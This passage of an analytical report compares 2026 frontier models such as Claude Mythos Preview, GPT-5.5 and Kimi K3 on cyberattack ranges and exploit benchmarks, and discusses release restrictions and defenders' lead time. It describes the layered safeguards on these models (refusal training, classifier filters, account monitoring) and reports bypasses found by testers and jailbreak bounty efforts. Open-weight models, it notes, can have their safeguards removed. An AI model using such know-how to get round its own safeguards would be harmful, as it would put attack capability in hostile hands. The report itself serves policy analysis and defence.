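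Beren has no inside information and does not address Anthropic's denial, which had appeared four days earlier. Anthropic said it did not "explicitly" train the model to attack software, but that does not rule out security problems among the model's programming exercises.

Both explanations are consistent with how quickly OpenAI caught up. Beren also expected rivals to catch up quickly, because exercises of this kind are relatively easy for another company to build. The explanations differ in that only Beren's allows a model to become excellent at hacking while staying mediocre at everything else.

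### How close were the companies in general ability?

The by-product explanation works only if OpenAI was near Anthropic's general level, and on one test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, it clearly was. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Mythos Preview scored 82.0%, 16.6 points more than Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day in February as Opus 4.6, had scored 77.3%. Mythos Preview was therefore a big improvement for Anthropic but less than five points ahead of a two-month-old OpenAI model, so GPT-5.5 needed to improve on that model only slightly to match it. The companies ran the test separately, so a gap of a few points may mean little.

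The results were different on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that was about 13 points above the record Opus 4.6 had set in February. So when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no OpenAI model had come close to its score on this test.

The pattern resembles the hacking results. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, which models work through at the command line, but was well behind on ExploitBench, which requires closely understanding one very complicated program. If hacking skill rises with general skill, Mythos Preview's lead in exploit development could come from its lead in programming. Two general tests are weak evidence for this, and direct training or a larger model could also explain the lead.

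A broader measure also suggests that OpenAI was close. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index, and it found that its models' progress sped up with Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, relays a claim by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who converted this result to Epoch AI's public index of general ability. In Naam's version, Mythos Preview breaks the trend for Anthropic's models but isn't an acceleration once other companies' models are included. If he is right, Anthropic was partly catching up with other companies.

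Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and keeps the details secret. If OpenAI had needed the same advances, its matching Mythos Preview within weeks would be surprising. Either OpenAI found something equivalent by itself, or the advances weren't necessary to reach this level on the institute's tests. They may still help explain why Mythos Preview could do some things that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

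### Was it just the usual pace of progress?

AI hacking skill was already improving so fast that any two leading models released in the same month might look alike. The AI Security Institute measures the pace by how long the models' time horizon takes to double. If the horizon is H now and the doubling time is d months, then after t months it will be

H × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months. Three months later, it had shortened that to 4.7 months, counting from when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. It also used METR's results to calculate a doubling time for programming.

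| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Hacking, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Programming, from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by only about 8% in 16 days (own calculation). None of the institute's tests could detect a difference that small. We should therefore expect near-equal scores from two companies that are both at the frontier.

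But this doesn't explain why two developers reached that level within weeks of each other. The institute fits its trend line to the best models at each date, whoever made them, so the line doesn't show how far behind the second company is. A company six months behind would have a time horizon about 41% as long as the leader's.

A steady trend also doesn't fit the results, because both models were substantially above the trend line. Something seems to have improved both companies' models at about the same time, possibly new chips. Beren thinks Mythos Preview belongs to a generation of much larger models that the latest chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell series, made practical. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on Blackwell systems. This doesn't show that the chips caused the jump, but companies that buy similar hardware at similar times would tend to improve together.

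### Two models above the line

The institute says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. They came out so close together that they give almost no information about the slope, even though they both suggest a higher level. In this invented example, the best models have a time horizon of four hours in April, when the old trend predicted one hour:

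| What happens next | April 2026 | About nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| The old trend catches up with the jump | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| The jump lasts, and growth continues at the old pace | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Growth is now twice as fast | 4 hours | 64 hours |

All three rows agree in April. Only later models can separate them.

If both models' results have the same cause, such as new chips, they are also closer to one piece of evidence than two. The institute's tests were too short to measure how far above the line the models were.

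A single model can easily change the trend in Anthropic's general index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the system card, gives the yearly rates behind Anthropic's estimates. If the faster period begins with Opus 4.5, the rate of progress less than doubles, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it begins with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview, the rate more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4. Anthropic doesn't know whether the faster pace will continue.

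The institute's 4.7-month estimate is more stable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the models behind it is left out. Likewise, adding Mythos Preview to METR's results shortens the doubling time for programming only slightly, from 4.2 months to four.

Some analysts doubt that there was a jump. *How good is Mythos?* cites CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But CyberGym is nearly saturated, which would keep any model close to the trend, and Epoch AI's index puts both models above trend.

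### The gap in development was longer than 16 days

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by about 10 March the company had warned US officials that a new model would make cyberattacks much more likely. So Anthropic knew about the model's hacking ability roughly a month before the public did.

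OpenAI was further behind at that point. In late March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished the initial development of a model codenamed Spud, as Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Altman expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. Given the timing, Spud was almost certainly GPT-5.5. The initial development was pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

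The size of the gap depends on which dates we compare:

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 16 days |
| Mythos Preview in internal use, 24 February | Outside testers have GPT-5.5, 2 April | 37 days |
| Mythos Preview in internal use, 24 February | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 58 days |

The middle row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though neither of its dates is exact. OpenAI's staff also used an unfinished GPT-5.5, perhaps before 2 April, and some version of Mythos Preview must have existed before 24 February. A reasonable estimate of the development gap is about five weeks, roughly twice the gap between the launches.

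Even five weeks is a short gap. At the institute's February estimate of the pace of progress, time horizons would grow by about 20% in that time (own calculation), which would still be too small a difference to measure. The dates therefore make the match less sudden, but OpenAI was still close behind.

They also rule out the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. News of Mythos Preview had leaked about two weeks earlier, but Altman's memo dates from around the time of the leak, and pretraining was over by then. OpenAI could at most have adjusted the later stages of training after the leak.

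### How good were the forecasts?

On the day of the announcement, Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that other companies would release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), which reported his prediction, also cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising one for a small group of companies. Three days later, Nolan wrote that Spud could reportedly match Mythos Preview in hacking. Nolan also quoted Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who thought others could replicate such results "if not already, at least very soon".

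GPT-5.5 matched the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview on the institute's tests in April, but has not clearly matched the newer one. The forecasts therefore score differently against the two:

| Forecast | Against the earlier checkpoint | Against the newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Graham: 6 to 18 months | Much too slow | Not refuted by GPT-5.5 |
| Axios' source: OpenAI is finalising a similar model | Right | Unproven |
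| Nolan: Spud could match Mythos Preview | Right | Unproven |
| Eriksen: already, or very soon | Right | Unproven |

Even with the dates corrected, Graham's forecast was wrong if measured against the earlier checkpoint, because OpenAI needed less than two months from Anthropic's first internal use, not six. But Graham presumably meant the model that Anthropic was giving to its partners, which by Graham's own account was the newer checkpoint. Measured against that version, the forecast period began only in October 2026, so GPT-5.5 came out too early to settle it. The other forecasts were vaguer. "Very soon" has no deadline, and Axios' source may have meant a specialised security model that OpenAI was preparing separately from Spud.

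Anthropic later predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that "many other AI companies" would have such models within six to 12 months. GPT-5.5 comes from only one rival, so it doesn't settle that forecast either.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Platformer on 7 April that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up in finding bugs. Beren expected existing open models to reach similar attack skill within a year, given the right training. If an open model hacked as well as Mythos Preview while remaining clearly behind in general ability, that would be strong evidence for direct training, the explanation behind Beren's forecast, and against the by-product explanation.

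## How soon did other models reach this level, including ones anyone can download?

Newer closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed the April level within about three months. No open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) had reached it in any result the institute had published by late October 2026. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came closest, completing The Last Ones in one of ten attempts in July.

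### Closed models from June onwards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The institute had tested early checkpoints of it, and Anthropic included the institute's conclusions in the model's system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and summarised the institute's results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| | Available from | The Last Ones | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | – | 3 of 10 | 68.6% in April |
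| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 7 April, partners only | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 2 of 10 | 71.4% in April, 85.0% in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 6 of 10 | similar to Mythos Preview, ahead of GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7 of 10 | 95.0% |

GPT-5.5's expert score rose by almost 14 points between April and July, so Sol's 95.0% can't be compared with the April figures. The institute must have changed the tasks or the number of attempts, because no whole number of successes out of 105 gives 85.0% or 95.0% (own calculation). OpenAI says its figures for older models come from recent snapshots, which may differ slightly from the launch versions. Sol's ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 in July could be due to chance, since the margins of error are ±9.8 and ±11.6 points.

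The card lists two complete runs of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5, but the institute reported three in May. GPT-5.5-Cyber may have completed the third, or OpenAI may have repeated the April count.

In its June results, the institute found Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview on the expert tasks and ahead of GPT-5.5. That suggests Mythos Preview was by then ahead of GPT-5.5 too, whereas GPT-5.5 had been ahead on 30 April. The institute gave no scores, and it may have used the newer checkpoint.

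Sol completed seven runs and GPT-5.5 completed two, which is not quite enough to show a difference (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test). The evidence for a difference is stronger if we combine the models. Mythos 5 and Sol completed 13 of 20 runs, while GPT-5.5 and the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed five of 20 (p = 0.02, own calculation).

Sol's release allows a second estimate of how far OpenAI was behind. If Anthropic's partners had the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview starting on 7 April, OpenAI took 93 days to release Sol, which had a similar count on The Last Ones. That is about half the minimum of six months that Logan Graham had predicted.

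Newer models were not better at everything. In June, Mythos Preview was still the only model to have completed Cooling Tower. Mythos 5 failed to complete it, reaching two of the seven milestones, both on the industrial equipment.

The institute had also built a third range, Doing Life. It resembles The Last Ones but has some basic defences: anti-virus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and cryptographic signatures that stop an attacker from altering network traffic. The range records detections, but nobody acts on them. No model had completed all 23 steps by July. Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in one. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model the institute had tested by June, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

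Irregular saw less improvement in Sol and rated it equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. On FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in current products and try to exploit them, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws Sol found.

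### A larger step in September

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In OpenAI's tests on widely used, well-defended software, Sol had got further than GPT-5.5 with at least one flaw but had never produced a complete working attack.

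Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the same conclusion. Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on the long scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored below 30% in the spring, though the set of scenarios has changed since then.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, also did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, in the company's own tests. It turned Firefox flaws into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it averaged 12.61 of the 16 capabilities, up from 10.75 for Mythos 5 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview.

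The institute called the April models similar based on different tests from these. It had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. For Astra, the institute's blog lists a study of unsanctioned attacks in simulations, but the institute had announced no cyber range scores by 26 October.

### Open-weight models up to June

To measure how far open models trail closed ones, the AI Security Institute looks for an earlier closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases. In a study published in July, it ran two leading open models on its cyber ranges and on 70 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

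| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed match on the tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Result on The Last Ones | as far as Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full range run | $46 | $1.19 |

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was the stronger of the two. It matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of task difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long attack. The institute also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results, because it has only a few ranges.

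From these results, the institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller than the new estimate, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may vary. A low price helps an attacker with tasks the model can already do, but much less if every run stalls at the same step.

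GLM-5.2 was still far below the April level. CAISI measured it on the same two tests as the April models:

| | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag tasks) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

The institute warns that its estimate does not predict whether future open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out by February, before that jump. Open developers therefore took four to seven months to match the earlier, steadier progress, which is weak evidence of how quickly they could match a sudden jump.

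If the same gap applied to GPT-5.5, an open model would match it between late August and late November 2026. But Epoch AI's index put GPT-5.5 three months ahead of the trend. If open models kept following the old trend at the same distance, they would take three months longer, matching GPT-5.5 between late November 2026 and late February 2027. They would match the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners had, which was seven months ahead of the trend, between March and June 2027. These dates are this report's own rough calculations and only illustrations, because the index uses a different mix of tests from the institute's.

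### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, at first only as a hosted service. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later, before the planned release of the weights. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, complete runs | – | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 (earlier checkpoint) |
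| The Last Ones, average steps (of 32) | 11 | 17 | about 22 | about 22 (earlier checkpoint) |
| ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

The ExploitBench scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from CAISI's earlier report, which listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4% instead of 24%. The real gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 may therefore be slightly larger than the nine points in the table.

The number of complete runs doesn't show whether Kimi K3 had caught up. OpenAI initially reported one complete run in ten for GPT-5.5 too, but a model that succeeds in one of ten runs could have a true completion rate from under 1% to about 45% (own calculation).

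The average number of steps is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged about 15 steps in its nine incomplete runs, compared with 19 to 20 in GPT-5.5's incomplete runs (own calculation). Kimi K3's overall average of 17 is close to Opus 4.6's average of 16. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, so on this measure Kimi K3 was a little over five months behind the closed models, which is within the institute's estimate for the earlier open models.

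Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of ExploitBench, in which a model runs its own code. The most capable closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 also never reached it in the benchmark's main test, so this result doesn't distinguish Kimi K3 from GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3 therefore did not match the April models, but it does share one ability with them. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a foothold inside. That is close to the institute's judgement of GPT-5.5 in April. By July, however, the most capable US models had improved, averaging 28.5 steps.

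Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. GLM-5.2 had refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it likewise refused none of ten exploit-development tasks. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The institute had planned to run Kimi K3 on its full set of tasks once the weights were released. As of 26 October, its blog listed neither that result nor a hacking assessment of any later open model. A newer open model may have reached the April level since July without a published test showing it.

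### How long do defenders have?

The institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. The length of that window depends on which events we count:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GPT-5.5 released, 23 April | 16 days |
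| Partners have the newer Mythos Preview, 7 April | GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar count on The Last Ones, 9 July | 93 days |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | Kimi K3, which also completes The Last Ones, released, 16 July | 100 days |
| A closed model is released | An open model gets a similar score | 4 to 7 months |

The first two delays are between closed developers, so they don't end defenders' preparation time. OpenAI can block requests and monitor and ban users. GPT-5.5's release also gave a capable model to defenders outside Anthropic's programme, but they had 84 days until Kimi K3 appeared, less time than Anthropic's partners had.

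The last two delays matter more because a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards. The 100-day delay is the time until an open model completed the attack at all. Open models have taken four to seven months to perform about as well as a closed one, and they may take longer to match the April models.

How much time defenders need depends on the weakness. The institute builds its ranges around common problems such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An organisation can start fixing these without an advanced AI model, and 100 days is a reasonable time to install existing updates and change passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to invest in such basics and in AI-assisted defence.

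Unknown flaws take longer, because someone has to find each one, write a fix and get users to install it. At the pace of their earlier AI-assisted fixes, curl's developers would fix about 65 to 125 flaws in 100 days (own calculation). In October, three months after Kimi K3 came out, they were still preparing fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities. For software like curl, finding and fixing flaws has already taken longer than the shortest of the delays before an open model reached this level.

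In July, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gave defenders an advantage, but warned that this advantage might shrink. Eight weeks later, it rated GPT-6 Astra capable of developing new attacks on well-protected systems. If open models follow Astra by the institute's estimate of four to seven months, they will reach its level between January and April 2027 (own calculation), when many defenders may still be fixing flaws that the April 2026 models could find.

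## What did the match mean for keeping such a model from the public?

The match weakened the case for keeping Mythos Preview from the public, but it didn't show that the restriction was unnecessary. Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet trust any safeguards to stop attackers from using it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 because it judged its own safeguards good enough. The companies disagreed mainly about safeguards, but the institute's scores compare what the two models can do. Within a few months, both companies were selling public models that block the most dangerous hacking requests and giving vetted security teams fewer restrictions.

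### Two release decisions

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, which began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It gave two main reasons. The skills that help the model find and repair flaws also help it attack, and similar models would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, so defenders needed to start early. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to release other models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less risky Opus model first.

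In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. A supporter could say that Anthropic went further than it had promised, and a critic could say that it was free to do whatever suited its business.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's hacking ability High, the level below Critical in its Preparedness Framework for dangerous capabilities. The model fell short of Critical because it had not produced a complete attack on well-protected software. OpenAI's internal safety advisers found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the remaining risk.

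A hacking request to GPT-5.5 has to get past several of these safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware. A fast automated filter picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which blocks high-risk answers. For ordinary users, the blocked answers include large-scale automated searches for flaws and attacks that chain several flaws together. If an account sets off the monitors too much, OpenAI can investigate, restrict or ban it.

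Verified defenders can get past some of these blocks through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. They can use GPT-5.5 to look for vulnerabilities or analyse malware, for instance, but OpenAI still blocks credential theft, stealth and attacks on other people's systems. From 1 June, individual members also needed phishing-resistant logins to use the most permissive models. OpenAI wanted legitimate defenders to have these tools without having "to centrally decide who is allowed to defend themselves".

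Both companies therefore gave the riskiest functions only to people they had vetted. They disagreed about whether filters could keep those functions from everyone else. On 22 May, a month after GPT-5.5's release, Anthropic still wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos Preview.

### The case that the restriction was needless

Opinion on Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos had already split before GPT-5.5 came out. The law firm Stephenson Harwood describes supporters who praised Anthropic for restricting a powerful model and warning the world early, and critics who called the announcement hype and fear-based marketing. Some critics compared it to 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 was supposedly too powerful for general release. Willison (2026) took Anthropic's side on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting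 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The institute's results gave critics a more concrete argument. If GPT-5.5 is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and anyone can buy it, then withholding Mythos Preview protects nobody. Schneier noted both premises in mid-May. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic might have been able to skip the extra caution. It also mentioned critics' suspicion that Anthropic's real reason for withholding the model was a shortage of computing power.

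This is a better argument against continuing the restriction than against starting it. On 7 April, no other model with these abilities was on sale. After 23 April, releasing Mythos Preview would have added only the danger from what it could do beyond GPT-5.5. There was still some added danger, because Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

The argument also assumes that OpenAI was right to release GPT-5.5. If the two models are equally dangerous, either Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI was too bold, and it's impossible to tell which from their equal scores.

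Some indirect evidence supports the idea that Anthropic lacked computing power. When Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it once there was enough capacity. That model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview. If prices reflect running costs, Anthropic would have found it even harder to supply Mythos Preview in a general release in April.

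But a company short of capacity can raise prices or ration use without withholding a model altogether. Anthropic may also have had both motives. The stronger safeguards and the cheaper model arrived together in June, so the timing fits either explanation.

### What could the public actually use?

The critics treat the models the institute tested in April as the ones people could use, but Anthropic's partners probably had the newer, stronger checkpoint. If so, GPT-5.5 had matched a weaker model than the one Anthropic was restricting. Anthropic doesn't seem to have regarded GPT-5.5 as an equal either. It wrote in its 22 May update that models with similar hacking skills would "soon" be more broadly available, although GPT-5.5 had already been on sale for a month. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in seeing its own model as unmatched.

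The institute also had a GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refuses fewer requests, so the model's scores don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the default filters on.

How well those filters protect depends on how hard they are to break. According to OpenAI, the institute found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before release and could not verify the final fix. OpenAI also says the launch version blocked every confirmed, high-severity workaround from its other outside tests, but this result covers only the methods those testers had found.

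If OpenAI's filters hold, its release of GPT-5.5 looks reasonable, but Anthropic could perhaps have released Mythos Preview behind similar filters. If they don't hold, skilled attackers could use GPT-5.5 from 23 April, and restricting Mythos Preview denied them only the abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. Either way, the restriction was less useful after GPT-5.5 came out.

### What did defenders fix in the time gained?

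Even a short head start can help if defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Many partners had a longer head start than the 16 days between the launches, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. By then, developers had patched several flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

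By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities its partners had fixed.

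It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

| Open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | By 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| – real | 1,587 |
| – real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and about nine in ten of the flaws they examined were real. Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, including some that nobody had checked first, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them.

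Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since its disclosure policy allows 90 days and some fixes appear without a public notice. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Anthropic says a fix took two weeks on average. If that average covers only flaws with a finished patch, it is too low, because it leaves out slow fixes that aren't done yet. A 16-day head start is therefore enough for some urgent repairs, but far too short for most of the flaws Anthropic found.

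The slow repairs support both sides of the dispute. If too few people are available to check and fix flaws, giving everyone the model would produce more reports but not necessarily more patches, and a delay would help maintainers catch up. But models can also write patches. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how severe they were, and companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can deal with a stranger's report, but this does show that defenders benefit from publicly available models.

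A small programme also leaves most defenders out. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 members by adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### Did GPT-5.5's release do any harm?

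The sceptics whom Epoch AI cited on 11 June pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview. Only seven weeks had passed since the launch, an attack may take months to be discovered, and investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

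Anyone who thinks the danger was exaggerated would expect seven weeks without a catastrophe, but so would anyone who thinks the danger was real and OpenAI's filters mostly worked. To tell which view is right, we would need to know how often attackers tried to use GPT-5.5 and how often they got what they wanted from it.

Epoch AI did not think the concern was just hype. It expected that wide access to Mythos-level abilities would require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

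### How did the companies release their next models?

The next releases brought the two companies closer together:

| 2026 | Model | Public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No access | About 50 organisations |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Riskiest hacking requests blocked | Fewer blocks under Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with hacking requests going to a weaker model | Mythos 5 |
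| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | No access until 9 July | About 20 companies at first |
| By 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable 5's filters detect a request related to cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic wrote that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

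As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. On 2 June, the company wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release, and on 9 June it wrote that it had. Critics could reasonably ask whether the safeguards improved that much in a week or whether Anthropic lowered its standard. But the release was also consistent with the plan Anthropic had announced in April.

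Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the abilities described in the report it had seen were widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5.

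This resembles the critics' argument from the spring that it makes little sense to restrict an ability people can already get elsewhere. But Anthropic was applying it to a demonstration it had reviewed of a few minor, previously known flaws, not to the attacks that had led it to withhold Mythos Preview. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

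Meanwhile, the US government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first group had around 20 companies.

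Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The preview lasted 13 days before the general release. Roytburg and Nolan link the government's new approach to concern in Washington about the hacking abilities of both companies' models. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told them that the government was using existing legal powers to create a "backdoor licensing regime". Other critics objected that the approach had no published criteria and no way to appeal.

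OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 stricter filters for its general release. It wrote that its safeguards for Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a less capable model, much as with Fable 5. OpenAI again kept the most sensitive hacking functions for trusted defenders. It also argued that broad access makes software safer.

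Anthropic kept the same split in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's separate arrangement with a programme that security professionals can apply to join. It has three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members move to one called Specialized Access. The programme resembles what OpenAI had offered since the spring, though OpenAI had also moved towards Anthropic's approach by blocking more.

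The match probably made a restriction like Anthropic's harder to sustain. A company that withholds a model on its own gives up sales and protects the public only until a rival releases something similar. For longer protection, the leading developers would have to agree on limits, or a government would have to impose them. But the match may not have caused the releases from June onwards, since Anthropic had wanted to release such models from the start.

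### What did the authorities tell defenders to do?

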